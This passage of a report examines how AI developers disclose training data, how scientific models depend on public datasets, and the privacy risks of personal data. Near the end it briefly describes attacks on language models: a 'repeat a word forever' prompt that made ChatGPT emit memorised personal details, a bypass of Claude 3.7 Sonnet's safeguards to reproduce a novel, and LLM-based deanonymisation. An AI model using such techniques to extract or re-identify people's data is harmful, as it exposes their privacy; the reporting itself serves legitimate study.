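Some of this gap exists because Pleias had an easier task. It had already publicly documented Common Corpus, whereas a leading developer has to describe crawled, licensed, purchased, user and machine-generated data. But NVIDIA also trained on more than 10 trillion tokens from a wide mix of sources, and it earned better grades than its large competitors.

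AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form explicitly asks for them. Most companies also mentioned Common Crawl without giving a version. The archive consists of dated snapshots, so without the date nobody can check whether a particular page was in the one the company used.

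Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it used them. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put one on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's documents.

### Which public datasets companies name

Four summaries from July to September 2026 show the range: Google's, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models.

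| Model | Public datasets named | Government or legal material mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Patent repositories, "legal and government resources" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | Public datasets and websites from the government and legal sectors |
| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | None |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | 22, including company filings and court records | Financial filings, patents, legal and regulatory text |

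OpenAI and Google confirm that government material is in the training data of leading commercial models, which the unlearning experiment could only suggest. OpenAI places it among the most relevant domains it crawled. But neither company identifies an agency, portal or dataset, so a reader cannot tell from either document whether Britain's unemployment table was included.

The form asks for the names of large public datasets. Google lists only the sectors "educational, government, legal, and research". OpenAI names one dataset, in a sentence that also appears, with a different model number, in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

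In describing Claude Opus 5's training data, Anthropic refers only to Common Crawl and to "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face. It does not mention government sources, but the model may still have been trained on them, because Common Crawl contains government websites. In the notes on its *Claude Opus 5* page, AI Accountability Lab accepts Anthropic's description of its crawlers but finds too little detail about what they collected.

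NVIDIA's list is far more informative. It includes EDGAR (the SEC's database of company filings), American court records from Court Listener, papers from arXiv and peS2o, and the Common Pile. This is the clearest documented case of a large company training on one of the big open corpora and on official filings that it identifies by source. The list also seems to go beyond the legal minimum, since it includes a set of a million chatbot conversations, which could hardly reach 3% of a body of text measured in trillions of tokens. The list includes no national statistics office or open data portal.

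NVIDIA also named two domains it had crawled, github.com and youtube.com, in a summary dated three days after the Dublin auditors reported that nobody had named any. Two domains would be the top tenth only if the company had crawled about 20, which is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of acquiring "large-scale web text". In its summary for an earlier model, Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, NVIDIA left the line for crawled domains blank.

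### Trade secrets and California's law

Developers' main defence for disclosing so little about their training data is that their choice of data is a trade secret. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact mix, because working out how heavily to weight each source takes experiments like those behind the Common Pile, and a competitor with the results could skip that work. The AI Act's preamble requires the summary to take account of trade secrets, so the European Commission does not ask for the mix of sources. It says it wants to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

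The trade-secret argument is much weaker for the names of open datasets. Anyone can download the SEC's filings, so the only secret is that a company chose to use them. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argues that trade secrets "should not serve as a blanket justification" for withholding information that others have legitimate reasons to see. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it also argues that the major developers use much the same public data, so their lists of domains would look alike. If that is right, publishing the lists would reveal little.

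NVIDIA's example suggests that a company can name the public datasets it trains on and stay in business. But NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips and lets people download its Nemotron models, so it has less to lose from disclosure than a company that sells access to its model.

How much detail EU law requires in practice will depend on the AI Office. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating whether companies' training summaries comply.

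California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It must also say whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain.

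The questions about owners and the public domain could in principle reveal government datasets. However, the law provides no standard form, does not require a list of crawled domains and sets no specific penalty, so companies have much freedom to decide what "high-level" means.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in late December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on.

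## Which scientific and forecasting models depend on open data?

Companies that sell chatbots rarely name the government datasets they train on, but developers of scientific models usually do, because other scientists expect to be able to check the method. In several fields, the leading models learn mainly from the same one or two public datasets, which publicly funded scientists took decades to build. Depending on the field, these models predict the shape of a protein, the air pressure over the Atlantic or the energy of a crystal.

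### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. RCSB PDB (2026), the American centre that maintains the archive, counted 251,806 structures on 1 April 2026. The total has since passed 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*.

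Most journals will not publish a structure until its authors have deposited it, and many funders also require deposit. Public agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan pay for most of the archive's work. The archive releases its data under CC0, which sets no conditions.

In *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a 2025 review, Berman and Burley estimate that replacing about 227,000 structures would cost nearly $23 billion, or roughly $100,000 each. At that rate, 260,000 structures would cost about $26 billion. Berman and Burley have both led the American centre, so they have an interest in a high figure, and a developer might not need every structure. For example, the archive has more than 700 structures of a single HIV enzyme, many with a different drug candidate attached. These add little for a model that predicts the shape of a protein on its own, but a model needs them to learn how drugs bind.

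The best-known model trained on the archive is AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain how it works in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The user supplies a protein's sequence of amino acids. Software searches public databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that corresponding amino acids share a column. If two columns tend to change together, the amino acids at those positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. The network uses these patterns and any known shapes of similar proteins to predict where each atom sits. Training brings these predictions closer to the positions found by experiments.

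AlphaFold 2 depends on two kinds of public data: known protein structures, which it learns to predict, and protein sequences, which it uses as clues. The team limited the structures to those released by April 2018. The sequences are far more numerous, with one database covering 2.2 billion. Removing that database lowered the average accuracy score by only 0.4 points out of 100, and removing another, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, so either database can largely make up for the loss of the other, but the model needs at least one of them.

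The team also used sequences to supplement the known structures. An early version of the model predicted shapes for about 356,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. Three-quarters of the final model's training examples came from these predictions and the other quarter from the PDB.

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. DeepMind released the code and parameters on terms that allow commercial use. It also helped to build a free database of predictions for over 214 million sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*).

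### From AlphaFold 3 to a private model

DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model predicts the way proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. On 428 recent structures of a protein with a small molecule attached, it did much better than standard software for predicting how drugs bind, even though that software was given part of the answer. The training data again came from public sources.

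The terms of use became much stricter with AlphaFold 3. DeepMind at first offered the model only through a website that did not let scientists test potential drugs. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that the company described this as a balance between access for research and its commercial interests. After scientists complained that they could not reproduce the results, DeepMind released the code, and researchers can now apply for the parameters. The application form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, limits the parameters and the model's predictions to non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations. Users may not train a similar model on the predictions, and Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion". Although AlphaFold 3 was trained on open data, its terms are closer to those of controlled-access data.

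The latest model is entirely private. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which predicts how a drug and a protein fit together, how strongly they bind, and where on a protein a drug might attach. In one test, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the pairs of proteins and small molecules least like the training data. The company published these results in a 27-page report with little detail on how the models work.

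Isomorphic Labs sells help with designing drugs rather than access to its software. It has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion from investors (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), before any of its drug candidates had entered clinical trials.

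Competitors can use the same public structures. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-2, an open-source model that predicts binding strength as well as shape. IsoDDE outperforms it, but Boltz-2 is still a useful model, built from largely public data by a group without Google's resources.

### Weather

Weather models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund, makes it for the European Union's Copernicus climate service. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, and ERA5 turns these measurements into a complete hourly map of the globe.

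To fill the gaps, ECMWF runs a physical model of the atmosphere for a short time, compares the result with the observations from a 12-hour window, and adjusts the modelled weather to fit them before moving to the next window. Forecasters do the same every day to set the starting point for their forecasts. For ERA5, ECMWF repeated the process over several past decades with a single version of its model, the one it used for most of 2016, so that changes in the software would not look like changes in the weather. This is called a reanalysis. The result combines measurement and simulation, and relies more on simulation where there were few instruments.

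Google's GraphCast model, which learns from this record, divides the globe into 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Each point has 227 values: five at the surface, including temperature, wind and rainfall, and six more, such as humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. One snapshot of the world's weather therefore contains about 236 million numbers.

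GraphCast takes two snapshots, one for the present and one from six hours earlier, and predicts how much each number will change in the next six hours. If X(t) is the weather at hour t and f is the network, the prediction is:

X̂(t+6) = X(t) + f(X(t), X(t−6))

Suppose ERA5 gives 9.0°C near London at 06:00 and 14.0°C at noon. The network uses the weather at both times, there and elsewhere, to predict a fall of 1.5°C by 18:00, to 12.5°C. ERA5 gives 12.1°C for that hour, so the error is 0.4°C, or 0.16 when squared. The training program scales the different quantities to make them comparable, averages the squared errors over the whole globe, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average. The average gives the least weight to the highest levels of the atmosphere.

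To forecast further ahead, GraphCast treats its own prediction as if it were a real observation. The forecast for midnight uses the actual weather at noon and the predicted weather at 18:00:

X̂(t+12) = X̂(t+6) + f(X̂(t+6), X(t))

Any mistake in the first step affects the second, so the developers trained the network on longer and longer chains, from one step up to 12, and scored every step against ERA5. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. A physical model takes about an hour on a supercomputer to solve equations for the motion of the air.

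Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on about 57,000 weather snapshots at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2017. They tested it on later years against HRES, then ECMWF's best single forecast. The main comparison covered 69 measurements at 20 times up to ten days ahead, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of the 1,380 combinations. Most of those on which it did worse were in the stratosphere. GraphCast also predicted tropical cyclone tracks better from about 18 hours to nearly five days ahead. HRES was better at predicting extreme heat 12 hours ahead.

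This scoring favours blurred forecasts. If a storm could be in either of two places, a forecast with a little of the storm in each usually has a smaller squared error than a sharp forecast that may put it in the wrong one. GraphCast blurs its forecasts in this way, unlike HRES. When the team blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the best scores, GraphCast still scored better in 88.0% of the comparisons, so blurring explains little of its lead. A blurred forecast is still less useful to somebody who needs to know how severe a storm could be.

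GraphCast also inherits ERA5's errors. Its developers left rainfall out of their main comparison because ERA5's rainfall figures have known errors. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) used GraphCast to make forecasts for 1979 to 2024 and found that their long-term averages were within a few percent of ERA5's. Such agreement is expected from a model trained on ERA5, and the paper warns that GraphCast is not an independent climate model. If GraphCast matches ERA5's average rainfall for a region, that is not evidence that ERA5's figure is right.

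### The weather systems now in use

GraphCast was a research project, but within about three years public forecasters were using similar models every day.

| System | Operator | Launched | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | ECMWF | February 2025 | Forecasts and parameters are open |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | November 2025 | Google supplies forecasts through its own products and cloud services |
| AIGFS | NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | December 2025 | Forecasts are open |
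| Earth-2 open models | NVIDIA | January 2026 | Anyone can download the models |

ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on its own daily estimates of the state of the atmosphere. NOAA started from GraphCast, a Google model trained on ERA5, and fine-tuned it on American estimates. The resulting free American public forecast therefore depends partly on European public data.

Google uses WeatherNext 2 in its search engine, maps and phones, and offers the forecasts to businesses through its cloud services. GraphCast's main weakness was that its single forecast blurred uncertain events. WeatherNext 2 addresses this by producing many sharp forecasts, which together can show the different ways a storm might develop. NVIDIA gives away its weather models, which run on the chips it sells.

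Most of these systems need public data every day, as well as for training. ERA5 appears about five days late, so forecasters must start today's forecast from a more recent estimate of the atmosphere, usually one from ECMWF or NOAA. Without new estimates, a weather model becomes useless within days, whereas a protein model would keep working even if the PDB stopped growing.

### Satellite images

The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land since 1972, and the European Union's Sentinel satellites have added images and radar since 2014. Both programmes publish open data, but the images are hard to use directly because clouds hide the ground in many of them and the satellites pass over on different days.

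Google trained its AlphaEarth Foundations model on about 3 billion observations, according to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026). They include Landsat and Sentinel images, radar, laser measurements of height, gravity readings, climate data from the ERA5 family and text from Wikipedia. For each 10-metre square of land and each year, the model produces 64 numbers that summarise what the instruments recorded there. It learns to do this by reconstructing the original measurements from the summary. It also learns to give nearly the same summary when some images are missing, which helps when clouds hide the ground.

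Similar places get similar sets of 64 numbers, though the individual numbers have no meaning on their own. A government that wants a national crop map can send surveyors to a few hundred fields, fit a simple statistical model that predicts each field's crop from its 64 numbers, and apply the model to the rest of the country. Without these numbers, it would need to survey far more fields or have a large model of its own.

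*AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) credits the European, American and Japanese public agencies that supplied the training data. Google also tested the model partly on public surveys, including a European survey of land cover at thousands of points. It released the model's yearly summaries for 2017 to 2024 under an open licence, but not the model itself. Outsiders can therefore use those summaries but cannot make one for an earlier year or for the weeks after a flood.

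IBM and NASA trained a model called Prithvi on Landsat and Sentinel images, and anyone can download it, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Using Prithvi requires more computing skill than looking up 64 numbers, but the user does not have to wait for Google to publish a new map.

### Genomes

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from public archives, covering more than 100,000 species. They left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

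Researchers can use the model to estimate whether a mutation is harmful by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a stretch of DNA with and without the change. If the change makes the sequence much less probable, natural selection has probably tended to remove similar changes, so the mutation is more likely to be harmful. For mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, the Arc Institute found that this approach could separate harmful changes from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy.

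The Arc Institute released its model's parameters, code and training data, and anyone may use them commercially. Google trained AlphaGenome on public laboratory measurements to predict how DNA changes affect gene activity, but has kept more control over it. Under Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, Google decides which organisations receive the parameters. The two models rely on public data to a similar degree, so the difference in access comes from the developers' choices.

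### Materials

The Materials Project is a database of crystals, including possible materials for batteries and solar cells. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California runs it, mainly with money from the US Department of Energy. Most of its figures come from computer calculations rather than laboratory measurements. For each arrangement of atoms, the project calculates an energy by approximating how the electrons behave. If no other combination of the same elements has a lower energy, the crystal should be stable.

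These calculations are slow, so DeepMind trained a model called GNoME to estimate the results. DeepMind generated candidate crystals from known ones in the Materials Project and similar databases, for example by swapping one element for another. GNoME selected the most promising candidates, conventional software calculated their energies, and DeepMind added the results to the training data for another round. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable.

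A stable crystal may not be useful, and a laboratory may be unable to make it. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. GNoME greatly increased the number of candidates, but researchers cannot tell from the calculations behind the database which are worth making.

DeepMind published the list under a non-commercial licence but did not release the model. Microsoft released its own model, MatterGen, for any use. MatterGen generates crystals to match a requested property, such as a certain magnetic strength. Microsoft trained it on about 600,000 structures from two open databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria.

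### The fields compared

In the table, "open" has the same meaning for models as for data.

| Field | Main public data | Main public funders | Commercial users | Is the model open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | PDB; sequence databases | US, European and Japanese research agencies | Isomorphic Labs; drug companies | AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-2: yes. AlphaFold 3: non-commercial use only. IsoDDE: no |
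| Weather | ERA5 | European Union; ECMWF's member states | Google; NVIDIA | AIFS: yes. WeatherNext 2: no |
| Satellite images | Landsat; Sentinel | US government; European Union | Google; IBM | Prithvi: yes. AlphaEarth: maps only |
| Genomes | Public sequence archives | US, European and Japanese research agencies | NVIDIA; Google | Evo 2: yes. AlphaGenome: at Google's discretion |
| Materials | Materials Project | US Department of Energy | Google; Microsoft | MatterGen: yes. GNoME: no |

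Every field in the table has at least one open model and one that its developer restricts. Open data makes the open models possible, but it does not stop developers from restricting the models they train on it. Universities, public agencies and non-profits made several of the open models, while Google made most of the restricted ones. Google's terms became stricter as its models became more useful for designing drugs, and the models' commercial value seems to explain this better than their data does.

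### How replaceable is each dataset?

In most of these fields, the existing archive is unlikely to be lost because so many people have copies. Berman and Burley count about 500 other databases that redistribute material from the PDB, and most large drug companies keep the whole archive on their own computers. The supply of new data is harder to secure because it depends on continued funding for laboratories, weather stations and satellites.

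The Materials Project would be the easiest to rebuild because it mainly requires computing time, which large technology companies have in abundance. In 2024 Meta released more than 100 million similar calculations, far more than the public database had. But some of the project's calculations start from crystals that chemists discovered and measured over many decades, and computers cannot recreate those measurements.

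ERA5 is also easier to replace than its importance suggests. Japan and NASA make their own reanalyses, though with less detail, and ECMWF is already working on a successor, ERA6. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) puts the expected release of the first part, which covers 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027.

A newer method may make reanalysis less necessary. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a system that learns to predict future observations directly from past ones, without first building a complete map of the atmosphere. ECMWF began bringing it into real-time use in November 2026 and says that its forecasts can capture significant weather events. If the method becomes as accurate as the established ones, developers will no longer need ERA5 or the daily starting maps. They will still need the observations, including records from past decades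 that cannot be collected again.

The same is true of satellite images. Landsat and Sentinel could partly replace each other today, but for most of the world, only Landsat covers the 1970s and 1980s in any detail. A company that launched better satellites still couldn't get pictures of a forest that farmers cleared 40 years ago.

Genome data is moderately hard to replace. Sequencing has become cheap, and a laboratory can sequence most living species again. Collecting samples from thousands of places is harder and may require permission from the countries concerned, some of which want companies to pay for using the data.

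Most companies could not replace the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in practice. Its data could in principle be collected again, because proteins do not change the way weather and forests do, but this would cost about $26 billion and take many years and the cooperation of thousands of specialists. AlphaFold's predictions are a poor substitute because they are less accurate than good experiments, and a new model trained only on them would tend to repeat their mistakes.

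### Where companies add private data

Since competitors can all download the same public data, a company needs better methods or data the others lack to gain an advantage. In most of these fields, private data adds detail where public data is sparse.

The American weather company WindBorne flies balloons that stay up for days and measure the air over oceans, where there are few other instruments. It uses the readings in its own AI forecasts and also sells them to NOAA. Planet Labs photographs nearly all the Earth's land by satellite every day, at a resolution of about three metres. Its images are much sharper and more frequent than Landsat's, but its archive is far shorter, so the images are better for finding a new building than for studying how a coastline has moved since the 1970s.

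The British company Basecamp Research collects DNA from remote places, under agreements with the countries involved, and trains models on the resulting data. In materials, Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories that make and test new substances. The Materials Project mostly lacks experimental results of this kind, including the failures.

Drug companies have the largest known private data collection in any of these fields. Berman and Burley estimate that the companies hold at least 100,000 structures of proteins with potential drugs attached, kept as trade secrets. They argue that companies could release many of these at no cost to shareholders, because the research behind them no longer gives anyone a competitive advantage. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others have instead agreed to help train OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on structures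 that stay on each company's own computers.

It is unclear how much private data helps. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic uses public data, synthetic data and data that it tries to license, and that the versions it builds for its partners draw on different sources. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to obtain drug companies' structures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of IsoDDE's success comes from those structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making large gains with public data.

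Corso runs a non-profit that builds models from public data, so he has a reason to think public data is enough, but he also knows better than most how much improvement is still possible. Isomorphic could settle the question by training the same model with and without the private structures and publishing both scores, but it has no plans to reveal how its models work.

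## What happens when the public data is about people?

Most of the datasets in the previous section describe molecules, air and land. When a dataset describes people, a use that the publisher allows can still harm them, and the law often gives them rights that the publisher cannot sign away. An open licence usually covers only copyright. The UK's Open Government Licence, for instance, does not cover personal data, which European law defines as any information about an identifiable person.

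Governments publish a good deal of personal data. Official registers list company directors, property owners and political donors so that the public can check on them. Far more personal data is publicly available but not open, and most health data is neither.

### Public records in training sets

In 2023 the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI ranked about 10 million websites by how much text each had supplied to C4, a filtered copy of a 2019 web crawl. Google had used C4 to train its T5 language model, and Meta had used it to train the first LLaMA. Two privately run copies of state voter lists ranked in the top hundred, coloradovoters.info at 40th and flvoters.com at 73rd.

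A voter list gives each voter's name and address, and often their party and date or year of birth. American states release these lists so that parties can campaign and outsiders can check elections. Some states, including California, restrict commercial use. A developer who downloads a web crawl that includes a voter list gets the names without those conditions attached.

C4 is now old, and the ranking shows only that the lists were in the training data, not that any model could reproduce a voter's address. But newer collections also contain public records about people. The open corpora described earlier include court opinions and company filings that name many litigants, witnesses and executives.

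A more recent audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), found much more sensitive documents in DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers gathered from Common Crawl for training image models. The auditors searched 0.1% of the set and found thousands of identity documents, including credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 job applications that they could match to real people. If the sample is representative, the full set contains hundreds of thousands of job applications.

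CommonPool's compilers used software to blur faces and protect people's privacy, but the auditors estimated that it missed about 102 million faces. The compilers distribute the links and captions under CC BY, an open licence that does not cover the images themselves. A passport scan in the set is therefore publicly available but not open data. Users have downloaded the set more than two million times, and deleting a link now would not affect their copies.

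### Matching records to names

Publishers often remove names, addresses and identity numbers from records before sharing them. If they replace the name with a code that still links one person's records, the result is called pseudonymised data. This protection fails when details left in the record also appear next to a name somewhere else.

In the classic case, from the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees shared their hospital records with researchers after removing the names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived, for $20. Six people on the list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode. With those three details, Sweeney could pick out his hospital record, which included his diagnoses and prescriptions.

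Simple arithmetic shows why so few details are enough. Suppose a district has 20,000 residents aged 0 to 79, spread evenly across birth dates and sexes. The number of possible combinations is:

80 years × 365 days × 2 sexes = 58,400

Each combination therefore has 20,000 ÷ 58,400 = 0.34 residents on average. The chance that no other resident shares a given person's combination is about e^(−0.34), or 71%. The table shows the same calculation for a full British postcode, which covers about 40 people, and for data that gives only the year of birth.

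| Area given in the data | Unique by full birth date and sex | Unique by birth year and sex |
|---|---|---|
| District of 20,000 people | 71% | Almost nobody; about 125 people share each combination |
| Postcode of 40 people | 99.9% | 78% |

Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans, and Philippe Golle later recalculated the figure as 63%. One method that American health privacy rules accept for removing identities therefore cuts birth dates to the year and postcodes to their first three digits.

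Making birth dates and postcodes less precise is not enough to protect people whose medical histories are detailed, because a rare diagnosis or the date of an operation can single someone out just as well. An attacker still needs to find those details alongside a name, which used to take a lot of work.

Language models have made it easier to re-identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used them to match pseudonymous online profiles to the people behind them or to their other accounts. In the best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The profiles were full of opinions and anecdotes, so the figures do not carry over to tables of hospital codes, but they make old assurances that re-identification is difficult less convincing.

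### What models repeat and infer

A model may also reveal personal facts directly, because it can memorise parts of its training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began to produce passages from its training data. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as a phone number or an email address. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt.

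Models are more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in the training data. A voter's entry that a dozen websites have copied is therefore more likely to be memorised than one that appears on a single page. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk.

More recent evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in its models' memorised text, but it relied on an automatic detector and one way of prompting the models. In early 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, and got it to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. The safeguards had hidden the memorised text without removing it. However, the novel is copied far more widely on the web than most people's addresses are. A current chatbot probably won't recite an obscure person's details, but nobody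 outside the AI companies can rule it out.

A model can infer personal details about people who are not in its training data, so deleting someone's data from the training set would not prevent such inferences. For example, a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn that way. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked for the writer's age, sex, income, location and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

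A model can also mix real facts with invented ones. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had said he murdered his children. The story was false, but it gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

### Which of the disputed datasets were open?

The largest disputes over AI and health data concern records that were never open.

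| Data | Who could get it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voter lists in C4 | Anyone, from private websites | Publicly available |
| Images in CommonPool | Anyone, through links | Publicly available |
| NHS records used for Foresight | Approved researchers, inside an NHS system | Controlled-access; never open |
| Genomic data in restricted US government archives | Approved users, for an approved project | Controlled-access; never open |
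| UK Biobank | Approved researchers, including those at companies | Controlled-access; never open |

These cases are still relevant to open data because they show that a use can go beyond what people agreed to even when somebody checks each application, and open data has no such check.

### Foresight and the pandemic records

Foresight is a model that predicts what will happen to a patient next. It works like a language model but learns from sequences of medical events, such as diagnoses, admissions and vaccinations. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it on Meta's Llama 2, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025).

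NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data on about 57 million people, covering over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Foresight was a research project, not a commercial product, and King's College London describes it as operating entirely inside the NHS's secure research environment.

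Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, who had supplied them for Covid-19 research. In June 2025 two bodies that represent GPs said they had not known that NHS England was using the records to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the doctors asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law. NHS England agreed to pause it while its data protection officer reviewed the case. The chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners said GPs "want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

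The complaint was about permission to use the data. Nobody reported a leak, and NHS England said strict controls had kept the data secure. The case study describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, which could count as Covid research, but it also lists uses beyond Covid as a future goal. A model trained on more than 40,000 types of medical event can predict heart attacks as readily as the after-effects of an infection, so limiting the first research question does little to limit what the model can do.

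The project seems to have stayed paused. Some of its researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), an article by the patient privacy group medConfidential, points out that the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. The group asks what evidence supported the claims of success made at the project's launch. medConfidential firmly opposes Foresight, but its question is fair, and the researchers could answer it by producing checked results.

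The government has loosened the Covid-only condition. In November 2025, according to Mediformatica, the health department was planning a formal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that a 2026 direction authorised reuse of the data. The planned direction's title suggests that it applies to people who have agreed to take part in a study, which would not cover Foresight, because Foresight used records from almost the whole population without asking each person.

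### The American rule on trained models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, restricts generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data, as well as the data itself. Under its 2025 notice on protecting human genomic data, researchers may develop such a model for their approved project, but they may not share the model or its parameters outside the project or keep them after it ends. NIH is concerned that the model could reveal some of its training data.

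Research on patient records gives this concern some support. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) found that a model was more likely to leak information about a patient when the attacker already knew a lot about that person. An attacker who must first know a dozen test results gains little from the leak. NIH's rule makes no allowance for this and treats a model that memorises nothing the same as one that memorises a lot. It also stops other scientists from checking a published model and companies from selling one. The rule does not affect models such as Evo 2, whose training data came from open archives.

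### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health records, genetic data and questionnaire answers from about half a million British volunteers. Researchers have used this data to build useful models. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes one called Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 400,000 participants and predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Researchers then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

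In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff then found two more listings. According to DW, a British minister told Parliament that at least one of the datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, though without names or addresses.

An oversight committee reported in June that two of the three cases involved people who had no right to see the data (UK Biobank, 2026). One was a postgraduate at a Chinese hospital who used a colleague's login, and the other was a temporary employee at another hospital who used a registered researcher's account. The committee could not fully explain the third case. UK Biobank banned the institutions it considered responsible and suspended all access to its research platform.

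The sellers exploited a gap in the platform's controls. Since 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the data files UK Biobank supplied, but researchers still had to export their results to publish them. No software or person checked whether a "results" file was really a table with one row per volunteer. The committee believes the sellers altered the data slightly and exported it as their own work. According to the medConfidential article on the Adolescent Health Study, the full tabular data is only about 20 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

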